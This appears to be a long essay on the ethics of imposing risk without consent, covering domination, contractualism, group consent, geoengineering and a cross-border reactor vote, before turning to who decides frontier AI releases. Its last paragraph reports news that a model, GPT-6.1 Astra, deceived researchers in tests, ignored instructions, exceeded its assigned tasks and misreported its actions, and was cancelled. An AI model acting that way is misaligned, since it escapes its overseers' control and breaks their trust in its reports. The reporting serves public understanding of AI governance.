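### What the victim has lost

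These disputes are about how far a right against risk extends, and they don't settle what the right protects. Aaron James holds that people have an interest in avoiding risks, especially those outside their control. One way to respect this interest is to let people decide how much risk they take. The gunman, for example, could have let his friend decide whether to put the revolver to his own head.

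This explains why taking a risk differs from suffering one, but not what is special about the gunman. If a storm loosens a roof tile above a sleeping man, he has no more control over his safety than the gunman's friend has, but nobody has wronged him. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) object in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that James focuses on the control the victim lacks and says too little about the control the gunman has.

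Rahul Kumar explains the wrong in terms of what people are entitled to expect of one another. A pedestrian is entitled to expect drivers to keep the danger within acceptable limits, so a drunk driver who ignores those limits wrongs her even if he does not hit her. Kumar extends the idea to people who do not exist yet. In his example, described in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller 2018), a community chooses a slightly higher standard of living that carries a risk of a radiation disaster centuries later. He argues that this choice wrongs those later people even if the disaster never comes.

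Kumar's account works well for driving, where people already know roughly what to expect of drivers. It gives less guidance about a new technology, before anyone has established acceptable limits. Kumar also says that the drunk driver takes the pedestrian's life in his hands, which sounds like the pedestrian's main complaint. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that Kumar leaves this out of his official explanation, which covers only the broken expectation.

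John Oberdiek builds his explanation on that thought. Someone who endangers another person acts as if he had authority over her life, and in particular over which of her options are safe. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps around someone. Even if she never steps in one, she has fewer safe paths than before.

Steigleder raises two problems for the comparison. An employer who exposes a worker to the toxin that sickens only people with a certain trait closes no safe path if the worker lacks the trait, but the employer had no way of knowing that and should not have exposed him. When a construction crew digs holes in a sidewalk, fences them off and marks a way around, it reduces a pedestrian's options without wronging her. Steigleder concludes that the loss of options matters because of the danger, so it cannot explain why the danger matters. Maheshwari and Nyholm object to a different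 part of Oberdiek's account, where he describes people who wrongly presume to have authority over others. They argue that an employer who sends staff into danger often does have the power to do so.

Maria Paola Ferretti also appeals to lost options, but without the claim to authority. In her view, imposing a risk reduces a person's freedom by removing some of the combinations of things she could otherwise do, and respect for people as moral agents requires leaving them a certain amount of freedom overall. This account lets us at least begin to measure what someone has lost. But lost options alone do not explain the wrong, since a fallen tree and a reckless driver may make the same road impassable, and only the driver can wrong anybody. Ferretti also suggests that those who impose risks could offer new options as compensation, which might imply that the sleeping friend would have no complaint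 if the gunman gave him a car.

### Self-driving cars and office cleaners

Maheshwari and Nyholm test these explanations on two cases from *New York Times* reports. In Chandler, Arizona, Google's sister company Waymo was testing self-driving cars on public roads. Some residents threw rocks at the cars, slashed their tires, and waved guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

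The other case is from March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Cleaners in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them to clean Amazon offices without telling them that infected people had used the offices, while Amazon kept its technical and financial staff informed and protected. A cleaner in a similar situation at Citigroup said she would not have gone to her shift if she had known. She feared she had infected her husband, who was already ill, and asked who guaranteed her safety.

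Maheshwari and Nyholm think the residents and the cleaners were objecting to domination. Someone dominates you when they have the power to interfere with you and you cannot check that power. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose account they follow, discusses a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and would answer to nobody. Similarly, a company dominates people when it can decide at will, and without penalty, how safe they are.

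According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, companies had moved their trials to Arizona from states such as California to escape stricter safety rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. The company therefore had real power over the streets, so Oberdiek's idea of a mistaken claim to authority fits the case poorly. Ferretti could count the walks that became less safe, but the count would be the same if the residents had voted for the trial. When the cleaner asked who guaranteed her safety, she was asking partly about her next shift. An account based only on the options she had already lost would leave out that concern. On the domination account, she has a complaint as long as her employer can expose her to the risk again.

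Domination also explains why paying people is not always enough. If the contractors had given each cleaner a bonus afterwards, they could still have sent her into the next infected office without telling her about the infection. She would have needed that information and the ability to refuse without losing her job. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving people who bear a risk a role in deciding about it and a way to contest the decision, but they do not specify the procedure.

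Critics could say that the cleaners' real complaint is about employment, since employers dominate their staff in many ways even when no one is in danger. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination comes in degrees and may affect only some areas of life. An employer who already controls a cleaner's hours gains a new kind of power over her when he also controls whether she catches a disease.

The account also seems to count too many risks as wrong. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at a slight risk without asking them, and drivers do the same to pedestrians. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that these activities may contain an element of domination, but that their benefits often outweigh it. This reply is reasonable, but it means that domination alone does not determine which risks are permissible, and anyone who relies on it needs a separate way to weigh the benefits. The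 account also fails to explain why some risks are wrong to impose. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two healthy embryos, which exposed the resulting twins to unknown dangers. Domination in Pettit's sense is a relation between adults, so it cannot be what was wrong with endangering babies. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that imposing a risk can be wrong for more than one reason.

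Maheshwari and Nyholm's account fits the gunman less well than it fits the companies. The law forbids what he did, and he would go to prison if caught, so he lacks the unchecked power that a master has over a slave. While he holds the gun, his friend's life does depend on his whim, and Maheshwari and Nyholm think a single episode can be enough for domination. But the friend was just as much at his mercy a minute earlier, when the gun was still in the drawer. The right against risk explains better than domination does why pulling the trigger made things worse.

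### Can the risk be justified to each person?

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, offers a way to weigh benefits against dangers without simply adding them up. Under this theory, an action is permissible only if it is allowed by a principle that no single person could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and their objections are compared one by one. It would be wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, for example, because his objection is much stronger than any one of theirs, and they may not combine them. The test depends on what a person in Bob's position would have reason to reject and doesn't require anyone to ask him, so it is closer to hypothetical consent than to actual consent.

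The theory is straightforward when everyone knows what will happen to whom. With risks, it matters whether people object to their prospects beforehand or to what happens afterwards. Suppose a health program makes life slightly better for a million people but gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it. On a scale where a life in full health is worth 10 and death is 0, say each person gains 0.01. The risk reduces each person's expected well-being by at most 10 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.00001, which is a thousandth of the gain, so nobody has a reason to object to their prospects.

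If we judge the program by its outcomes, we should expect it to kill about one person. That person loses a whole life, while without the program nobody would have lost more than 0.01. Since the million small gains may not be added together, the objection to the death prevails, even though nobody knows in advance who will have it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1/*n* of suffering it, and the program just meets this condition. Like the chemical in the river, the program has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. With ten million participants, the chance would be more than 99.99%.

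Philosophers use the term "ex ante contractualism" for judging by prospects and "ex post contractualism" for judging by outcomes. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, which seems to forbid most useful large-scale activities. For example, debris falling from airplanes will eventually injure someone on the ground, and that person's objection is stronger than any passenger's interest in flying. The paralysis problem therefore returns, but only for risks that are large enough, or affect enough people, to make a victim foreseeable.

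Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) argues for judging by prospects, and Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting an earlier version of the article. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. If the doctors judge by outcomes, they should choose the first vaccine, because dying is worse than losing the use of a leg.

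Frick asks what the doctors should do if Ann were their only patient. If life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8, the first vaccine gives her 8, and the second gives her an expected 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same calculation applies to every other child. Doctors who chose the second vaccine could therefore tell the parents of every child, including those who died, that they had done what was best for that child given what they knew at the time, which doctors who chose the first could not tell any of the parents.

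Rüger finds this argument appealing but rejects it, because its verdict can change with what the decision-maker does not know. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist should save her, because her objection to dying outweighs any other hostage's objection to being disfigured.

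If the boxes are opaque, any of the hostages could be in the weak one. Shooting at it then gives each hostage a prospect of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. Shooting at the others gives each hostage (25/26 × 9.5) + (1/26 × 10), or about 9.52. If prospects are what matter, the shot should now be aimed at the weak box, killing the person inside. But one person is still certain to die so that 25 can avoid disfigurement, and the boxes being opaque seems a poor reason to allow that.

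Michael Otsuka's example, which *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses, has a similar structure. A hazard will either destroy the leg of a known man in Florida or expose forty million Californians to a small risk of death. If each Californian's risk is one in forty million, judging by prospects favors endangering the Californians, even though about one of them would be expected to die. Erman and Möller report that Sune Holm, who also defends judging by outcomes, argues that Frick's reasoning depends on an unsupported assumption. Holm also thinks that contractualists can judge by outcomes without forbidding the valuable activities that everyone wants to keep.

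Frick's argument from the single patient is most persuasive when the people in danger also receive the benefit, as all the vaccinated children do. It does not apply to people who bear the danger without the benefit. Endörfer describes an Amish farmer named Jeb who lives under a flight path, never flies, and loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people share Jeb's position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. Nobody could tell Jeb that allowing air travel was best for him. If we judge the policy by each person's prospects, he still has to tolerate air travel, because his small risk counts for less than what a passenger would lose from a ban.

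Endörfer then asks what Jeb is entitled to. Suppose $500,000 would compensate him for his injury. Airlines could promise that sum to anyone they injure, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths $0.50 in advance and nothing more. Both schemes are worth $0.50 to each person beforehand, so judging by prospects gives no reason to prefer the first. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, who has lost an arm, that the $0.50 was all he was due. A contractualist who judges by outcomes can explain why he should get the full amount, and can permit flying on the condition that he gets it. Compensation could not make the health program permissible in this way, because its victim is dead.

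### Which risks require consent?

If people had a right against every risk, however small, we would need others' consent even to make toast. If the right covered only risks above some threshold, a gunman would need his friend's consent to play ordinary Russian roulette on him, but nobody would need consent to dump chemicals in the river. If Smith is right that normal harms matter as well, the gunman needs his friend's consent however many revolvers he has to choose from, even if the number makes the risk very small.

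James thinks people should have a choice wherever someone can reasonably give them one. The contractors could easily have told the cleaners about the infections and let them stay at home, but a city can't let each pedestrian decide how much traffic to face. Oberdiek's reasoning suggests a wider requirement, since the natural way to avoid usurping someone's authority over her life is to ask her. Ferretti can accept a practice that nobody agreed to, as long as it leaves people enough freedom overall.

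Kumar and other contractualists think a fair rule is enough to justify most everyday risks without consent. A driver who keeps to the speed limit needs no permission from pedestrians, because they could not reasonably reject the rules that allow him to drive. How much a fair rule can permit depends on whether we judge it by people's prospects or by their outcomes. If we judge by prospects, the rule can expose even people who gain nothing, like Jeb, as long as the risk to each is small enough. If we judge by outcomes, a practice that will foreseeably injure someone must usually include compensation for most of the injury.

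On the domination account, who controls a risk matters more than how large it is. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, holds that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the system must not dominate anyone. Driving can meet both conditions where legislatures set the rules and courts punish drivers who break them. The trial in Chandler, as Maheshwari and Nyholm describe it, did not meet both, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. The residents could not avoid their own streets as easily as a cleaner might refuse a shift, so they would have needed a say in the decision as a group. This raises the separate problem of how a large group can consent.

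Steigleder requires consent or another special justification for a danger to very many people at once, even when the people in charge believe they can control it. Judging by prospects could permit the same danger without consent if everyone could expect to gain more than they risked. Some writers use this reasoning to defend accepting a chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives. But a practice is fair only if its victims are also looked after. Drivers buy insurance and airlines can pay Jeb because any given accident leaves most people unharmed. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

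## Can millions of people consent to a risk, and which of them must be asked?

The residents of Chandler could have accepted or refused the trial of self-driving cars only as a group, because the cars drove past all of them or none. People who demand consent to a shared danger like this are usually thinking of the consent a patient gives a doctor.

### Why consent works for a patient

Suppose a surgeon advises a patient to have her hip replaced. She can refuse, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent observes, this gives a single non-expert a veto over many experts. Her decision affects other people very little, because other patients can still choose whether to have the operation.

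Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, looks for differences between medicine and technology besides the obvious one, the number of people involved. Medicine has one aim, health, which almost everybody shares, whereas engineers serve many aims that people dispute. For example, Dutch campaigners against masts for third-generation mobile phones said that the existing masts were good enough for messages and called the new ones "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Patients also accept the basic premises of medicine by going to a doctor, while a person who lives near a mast may never have wanted anything from the phone company.

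Doctors can also usually describe a danger more consistently than engineers can. They test a new drug under controlled conditions and prescribe it for a narrow purpose, so the patient only has to decide whether a risk is worth taking for her own health, and she is the best judge of that. Engineers who assess a new technology have to make assumptions about how people will use it and what might cause it to fail, and different assumptions produce different estimates. Someone living near the mast therefore first has to work out how large the risk is. Asveld concludes that laypeople need more opportunity to debate technology than patients need to debate medicine, but that each layperson's judgment should be less binding than a patient's. Many European countries already invite members of the public to help assess new technologies, but treat their views only as advice.

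The case for more debate is stronger than the case for making laypeople's views only advisory. An engineer may know better than a resident how often a valve sticks, but Asveld agrees that whether a risk is worth taking is a moral question, and engineers have no special authority on moral questions. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. So a resident who distrusts the official estimate may be reasoning well.

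### Hansson's dilemma

Giving everyone in danger the patient's veto would bring back the paralysis problem. For example, a man could stop his neighbor from heating her house with coal because the smoke slightly raises his risk. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

Very little opposition would stop a project that needed everyone's consent. If each person agrees with probability *p* and decides independently of the others, the chance that all *n* people agree is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 99.9%, a group of 100 is unanimous about 90% of the time, a group of 1,000 about 37% of the time, and a group of 10,000 about 0.005% of the time. A city of a million would need a *p* of about 99.99993% to have an even chance of unanimity.

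Real people influence one another, so a town whose residents read the same newspaper and work for the same employer will be unanimous more often than the formula predicts. But a single person with unusual reasons can still block the project. A veto also encourages people to refuse risks they don't mind. If a project worth $100 million needs every resident's signature, the last one to sign can hold out for a large payment, so her refusal is weak evidence of what she thinks of the danger.

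The alternative is to take away the veto, so that some people bear a risk they refused. Häggström quotes Hansson's objection that this "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and in Hansson's view this means nobody should call it informed consent. The term matters because a company that claims a community's informed consent is claiming the same moral standing as a surgeon whose patient has agreed.

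Public health officials often face the same dilemma. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* explains that their measures normally target whole groups whose members cannot opt out, and that usually some members agree while others don't. A town that chlorinates its water can't pipe untreated water to the people who object.

Hansson thinks an even more serious defect of the medical model is that it invites the public to accept or refuse a finished proposal. A town that votes on an incinerator gets no chance to propose recycling more of its waste instead. Hansson would rather involve people earlier, while they can still influence the alternatives. He keeps informed consent for a company's dealings with individuals, such as its customers and employees.

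### Giving people less than a veto

The philosopher Jukka Varelius thinks groups can give informed consent without every member having a veto. He proposes that a person's power over a decision should depend on how much she has at stake. A veto may be appropriate in some cases, but he thinks it would be strange to let a landowner forbid others to use land that means nothing to him when they would die without it.

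It is unclear how to measure someone's stake when the harm might never happen. A reactor could kill the people who live next to it. If the possible loss of their lives earns each of them a veto, the reactor will probably never be built. If we multiply that loss by its tiny probability, none of them has enough at stake to get a veto. Varelius's proposal therefore needs a rule for how large a risk must be before it counts.

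One of Hansson's examples shows how badly someone with an unusually large stake can fare in a vote. Gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only competent repairman, he will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the manager releases the gas outside, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.1% chance of dying, so about ten deaths are expected. Hansson argues that a rational manager could spare the repairman even though more people would be expected to die.

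Suppose everyone in danger votes on what to do, and each votes for his own safety. With equal votes, the repairman loses by 10,000 to 1. If we weight each vote by the voter's risk of death, his vote counts for 0.9 and his neighbors' votes total 10, so he still loses. A veto would protect him, as it would if a doctor wanted to try an equally dangerous treatment on him.

### Consent to geoengineering

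Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere. Häggström thinks it may be the closest analogy in the literature to deploying superhumanly capable AI, because both could enormously affect almost everyone. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects wherever possible, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent.

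Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, doubts that anyone could obtain explicit consent to a project as large as geoengineering. Researchers would have to reach everyone affected, and they could not expect everyone to agree. They could not fully inform people about effects that scientists don't understand. It is also hard to see how anyone's agreement could be voluntary when nobody can opt out of the effects.

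Wong then considers whether officials could infer consent from people's other choices, a form of tacit consent. If drivers accept a one-in-10,000 chance of dying on the road each year, an official might conclude that they would also accept a sulfate program with the same risk. Wong objects that the comparison needs an objective measure of risk, and that geoengineering involves uncertainties that no such measure captures. People may also apply different standards to different activities, or change their standards over time. The official's method would let experts decide what everyone else had agreed to. Drivers also choose to drive and benefit from it, which may not be true of people living under a sulfate program.

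O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, objects to tacit consent more generally. If failing to protest counts as agreement, people have agreed to almost everything. They may have kept quiet because they did not notice or understand what was happening, or because they feared the consequences of protesting.

Hypothetical consent would not require asking anyone, but reasonable people might disagree about risk even in an imaginary discussion. Suppose a climate program has a 99% chance of making everyone somewhat better off and a 1% chance of leaving everyone destitute. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own place in it would guard against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average outcome. Someone applying Rawls's rule to the climate program would refuse it, while someone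 applying Harsanyi's might accept. A planner could assume that everyone reasons like Harsanyi, but Hansson points out that the decision would then rest on the rule for choosing, and the agreement would add nothing. Wong likewise suggests that if the values behind an imagined agreement justify a decision, a planner could appeal to those values directly.

### What people have agreed to

Even when people consent explicitly, O'Neill argues, they consent to something under a particular description, and their consent does not automatically extend to its consequences. Suppose villagers agree to a trial that scientists say will cool their region slightly. If the trial also weakens the summer rains, the villagers have not agreed to that, even if a climate scientist could have predicted it. Longer explanations don't solve the problem, because people have limited time and can absorb only so much.

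O'Neill suggests dividing consent into two stages. First the public approves a system, such as one for storing genetic data, and then individuals make limited decisions within it. DeCode, an Icelandic project that linked health, genetic and genealogical records, had a process of this kind, although critics objected to how the public stage was carried out. O'Neill also wants people to have simple ways to check that what they agreed to is being done, and to hold those in charge accountable.

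This can preserve something like a patient's consent when the system allows individuals to stay out. A patient could accept that a genetic database exists and still keep her own data out of it. But if a project changes the summer rains, a villager can't exempt his own field. For dangers like that, consent depends almost entirely on the public stage, and the result binds even people who voted against the system.

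Some advocates of consent to geoengineering have moved toward collective authorization. In 2009, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer argued that geoengineering research should require informed consent. By 2013, Wong reports, they had abandoned this medical model and held that decisions are legitimate if they come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong thinks the kind of consent people want depends on their political ideals. People who believe in participatory democracy tend to insist on explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may accept less.

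A person who is outvoted, unlike the patient, can no longer keep a danger away from herself. A national majority might approve a polluting factory that benefits the whole country but makes only the people nearby ill. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, describes two opposed principles for such cases. A collectivist would accept the factory if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, however these are distributed. An individualist would accept it only if each exposed person gains more than she risks. The article argues that the collectivist principle, taken to extremes, neglects individual rights, while the individualist one lets a minority block social progress. The condition that institutions must respect moral rights is meant to protect the people near the factory, but it works only if someone can enforce those rights against the majority.

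### Who belongs to the group

Even in medicine, a decision can affect someone the doctor never asked. O'Neill describes a young person who tests positive for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. The result can reveal that a parent who still feels well will develop the disease too, although the parent may have chosen not to find out. But if doctors needed the family's consent, relatives could stop the young person from learning about her own health.

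The usual proposal for larger groups is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It echoes the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The intuition, as Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, is that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, think the principle's simplicity attracts many people.

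The all-affected principle is not simple to apply. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* (2020), Angell and Huseby ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone's interests for her to have a claim to a vote. If only actual effects on people's health counted, the neighbors of a reactor that never leaked would have had no claim to a vote on that ground, and nobody could have known this until the reactor closed. A principle for risks therefore has to count possible effects. Angell and Huseby also argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. The organizers of a vote would then need to find out who has a stake and estimate how large it is.

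The political theorist Frederick Whelan raised a deeper objection in 1983. Who a decision affects depends on what is decided, so nobody can identify those people beforehand. If a council is choosing whether to build a road through the north or the south of a town, it can't know which residents will have traffic outside their homes until it has chosen.

Voting on who may vote doesn't help, because someone has to decide who takes part in that vote too. Arrhenius's *The boundary problem in democratic theory* quotes Whelan's conclusion that democracy cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". In the dispute over Ireland, which Arrhenius mentions, a Unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about which people should decide.

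The political philosopher Robert Goodin answers Whelan by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, so the council would consult both ends of town. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent version of the principle, but objects that it can no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries, because nearly any important decision might affect people almost anywhere. This objection matters much less for sulfate spraying or an AI system that might kill everyone, because everyone is exposed on any version of the principle. That makes it easier to identify who must be asked, although asking them all is harder.

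Other philosophers think only people whom a decision coerces have a right to vote on it. A law threatens its subjects with punishment if they disobey, while people abroad may suffer from it without having to obey. Arash Abizadeh, who holds a version of this view, argues that a state's border controls also coerce foreigners who want to enter, so the state owes them a say in those controls. David Miller replies that coercion means forcing someone to do a particular thing, whereas a border guard only prevents a foreigner from entering one country. The foreigner may still have other acceptable places to go.

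Even if Abizadeh is right, his argument does little for people who are put in danger without being ordered to do anything, as with pollution. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best account of what being subject to a law means. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the broader all-affected principle, which it needs as a supplement anyway. This makes sense for risk, because being forced to obey a law is only one way a government's decision can affect someone.

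### A reactor near a frontier

Suppose country A plans to build a nuclear reactor five kilometers from its border with country B. A has 15 million voters, of whom 60% want the reactor because it will provide cheap electricity. B has 4 million voters, of whom 20% want it. The area within thirty kilometers of the site has 40,000 voters from A and 160,000 from B. The plant will create jobs on A's side of the border, so 70% of A's voters in this area are in favor, compared with 10% of B's.

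| Who votes | In favor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in A | 9 million of 15 million (60%) | Approved |
| Everyone in A and B | 9.8 million of 19 million (about 52%) | Approved |
| Everyone within 30 km | 44,000 of 200,000 (22%) | Rejected |

The result depends on who votes, even if everyone's opinion stays the same. If only A's citizens vote, people hundreds of kilometers from the reactor help approve it, while a family in B that can see its cooling towers has no vote. Kant, who demanded a vote on each war, similarly gave the people of the enemy country no say.

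On the coercion view, the family has no claim to a vote on the reactor. A's government can force people in A to sell their land for the site, but it doesn't order anyone in B to do anything. If A planned to close its border after an accident, Abizadeh's argument might give the family a say in that plan, because A's guards would threaten force against people from B who tried to escape through A. Miller would ask whether they had another acceptable way out.

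The all-affected principle gives the family a vote, but it also gives one to people who live more than thirty kilometers away, because the wind could carry radioactive material much further. Rejecting the reactor would also affect people. If A burned coal instead, the smoke might blow into country C, whose citizens would have good reason to want the reactor. Goodin's version of the principle gives them a vote too. Weighting the votes by stake would give someone next to the reactor more influence than someone far away, but A, B and C would first have to agree on how large each danger is.

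The voters within thirty kilometers of the reactor shouldn't decide alone either, since that would exclude most of the people who need the electricity and everyone who might breathe the coal smoke. But a vote in A, however fair, cannot authorize A to endanger people in B who had no part in it. B's parliament could approve the reactor on their behalf, perhaps in return for inspections and a share of the electricity. Its approval would bind a family in B that opposed the reactor, just as A's vote would bind opponents in A. Opponents in both places would have had representatives who could refuse, even though they had not consented individually.

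### People who cannot consent

About 160,000 voters from B live near the reactor, but so do their children. When a patient can't decide, doctors turn to a proxy or to instructions the patient wrote earlier. A small child has written no instructions, so a parent usually decides and is supposed to do so for the child's sake.

Parents are less reliable proxies when they vote on a shared risk. A father who works at the reactor has to weigh his child's safety against his own wages with a single ballot. The child may also live with the danger for decades after the father dies. An extra vote for each child would give families more influence, but the father would still cast it. An official who represented only the children would avoid this conflict of interest but would know them less well.

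Future people don't yet have parents who could speak for them. Radioactive waste can stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and sulfate spraying could affect the climate later generations inherit. Wong points out that it is impossible to get explicit consent from everyone affected, because some of them do not exist yet.

Counting future people as members of the group also produces strange results. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in the future, more than a million for each of the eight billion people alive now. If proxies cast one vote for each future person, they could outvote the living whenever they agreed with one another, and nobody could check whether they had understood what future people would want.

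Whether to include future people at all depends partly on why we value democracy. If we value voting because discussion among voters improves decisions, future people can't contribute to that discussion. If we value it because it distributes burdens fairly, leaving out the people who will inherit the waste makes a fair distribution less likely.

Hypothetical consent also faces what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A national reactor program would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations different people would be alive than if the country had burned coal. A woman born in 2300 might owe her existence to the program that left dangerous waste under her town. If she is glad to be alive, she may also be glad that her ancestors built the reactors. It would be odd to count her gladness as permission to leave her the waste, since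 the same reasoning would excuse almost any policy that changed who was born.

For future people, then, limits on what the living may do are more useful than guesses about what those people would consent to. Under Kumar's account of what people may expect of one another, for example, the living may not leave behind an unreasonable danger, whoever inherits it. The living can also prefer options that a later generation could reverse. A waste store that engineers can reopen lets later generations decide what to do with the waste, but they must also pay to guard the site.

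### Permission without unanimity

The kind of consent a patient gives can't be the general standard for dangers that many people share, but it still applies wherever one person can refuse without deciding for everyone else. A's parliament may approve the reactor, for example, but its vote doesn't entitle the operator to send a welder into a radioactive room without telling him about the radiation, because he can refuse that job without shutting down the reactor.

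Medical ethics does not support the idea that the people in charge need no permission when nobody can obtain everyone's consent. Surgeons may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, but only for her own sake. Her inability to answer would not entitle them to try an experimental procedure on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a surgeon who exploits a patient's anesthesia in this way as grossly violating informed consent.

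Hansson's dilemma doesn't favor the person who wants to act, either. The objection to a universal veto, that one resident could decide for everyone, also applies to a builder who goes ahead without asking. People are normally free to do as they like with their own land, but that freedom has limits, particularly when other people's lives are at stake, and a builder who decides where those limits lie is judging his own case.

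The public doesn't have to approve every risky action separately. Drivers rely on traffic laws that legislatures can revise as they learn how many people cars kill. Legislatures have no such chance to learn from a new danger that could irreversibly harm millions of people at once, which is a reason to require a decision on that particular danger. O'Neill's point about descriptions applies to legislatures as well as to patients. A parliament that voted to fund research on reflecting sunlight has not approved spraying sulfate for the next fifty years, and scientists who wanted to start spraying would have to ask for that approval.

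## Who decides how frontier AI reaches the public, and who bears the risk?

A parliament can approve or refuse a particular danger only if someone tells it in time. AI companies usually train a model, test it and decide what to do with it before the public knows it exists. At the end of 2026, there was good evidence for the claim, made in the argument from lack of consent, that a few people make such decisions and other people bear a serious risk from them. But governments had begun to restrict some releases, so the companies no longer decided entirely alone.

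### The stages of a deployment decision

A developer makes decisions about a model long before customers can use it. During training, companies now let models practice as agents, which carry out tasks on computers over many steps without a person directing each one. Employees then use the model for their own work. Testers, some from outside firms, find out what it can do and may connect it to live systems. After that, the company can offer the model to a few customers, release it to everyone, or hold it back. It can also withdraw the model later, at least if the model runs on the company's own servers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't retrieve the copies others have downloaded.

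*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which tests to run, and which incidents to class as minor. An engineer who dismisses a strange burst of network traffic has made a decision that may affect other people's safety, even if no executive hears about it.

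The main developers have written policies for their largest decisions. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for a closer look) and requires risk reports. Executives then give their approval, in some cases after an outside review. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Executives therefore have the main say at both companies, and each company can rewrite its own policy.

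In an opinion article for the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa ask why firms that gain from moving first should largely decide when a model is too dangerous to release. They observe that voters can remove a government, but citizens cannot see into these companies and have almost no influence over them.

### Three decisions from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said only a select group of companies would get it. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a broad release. Anthropic named the arrangement Project Glasswing and said it would give the chosen organizations time to strengthen their defenses.

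A developer that holds a model back from the public and shares it only with chosen companies can still impose risk, because it decides who is protected first. A model that finds flaws in software can help owners repair them or criminals exploit them. Suppose a regional hospital writes its own patient-records software. If Anthropic leaves the hospital out and criminals obtain a comparable model six months later, the hospital will have had no chance to look for its flaws with the same tool. A hospital that buys its software from one of the chosen companies is better off, because the supplier can repair the flaws for all its customers.

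Anthropic's choice was probably safer for almost everyone than a general release, which would have given the model to attackers and defenders on the same day. But patients at both hospitals depended on a list that Anthropic drew up without their input.

OpenAI divided access differently when it launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to its launch announcement, a limited set of organizations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI had placed Astra at the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, and it reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A developer can thus release a model to millions of people while withholding its most dangerous abilities from nearly all of them.

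Later that month, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and went beyond its assigned tasks. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and gave no new date. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as shirking tasks less often, but did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorized or tell them accurately enough what it had done.

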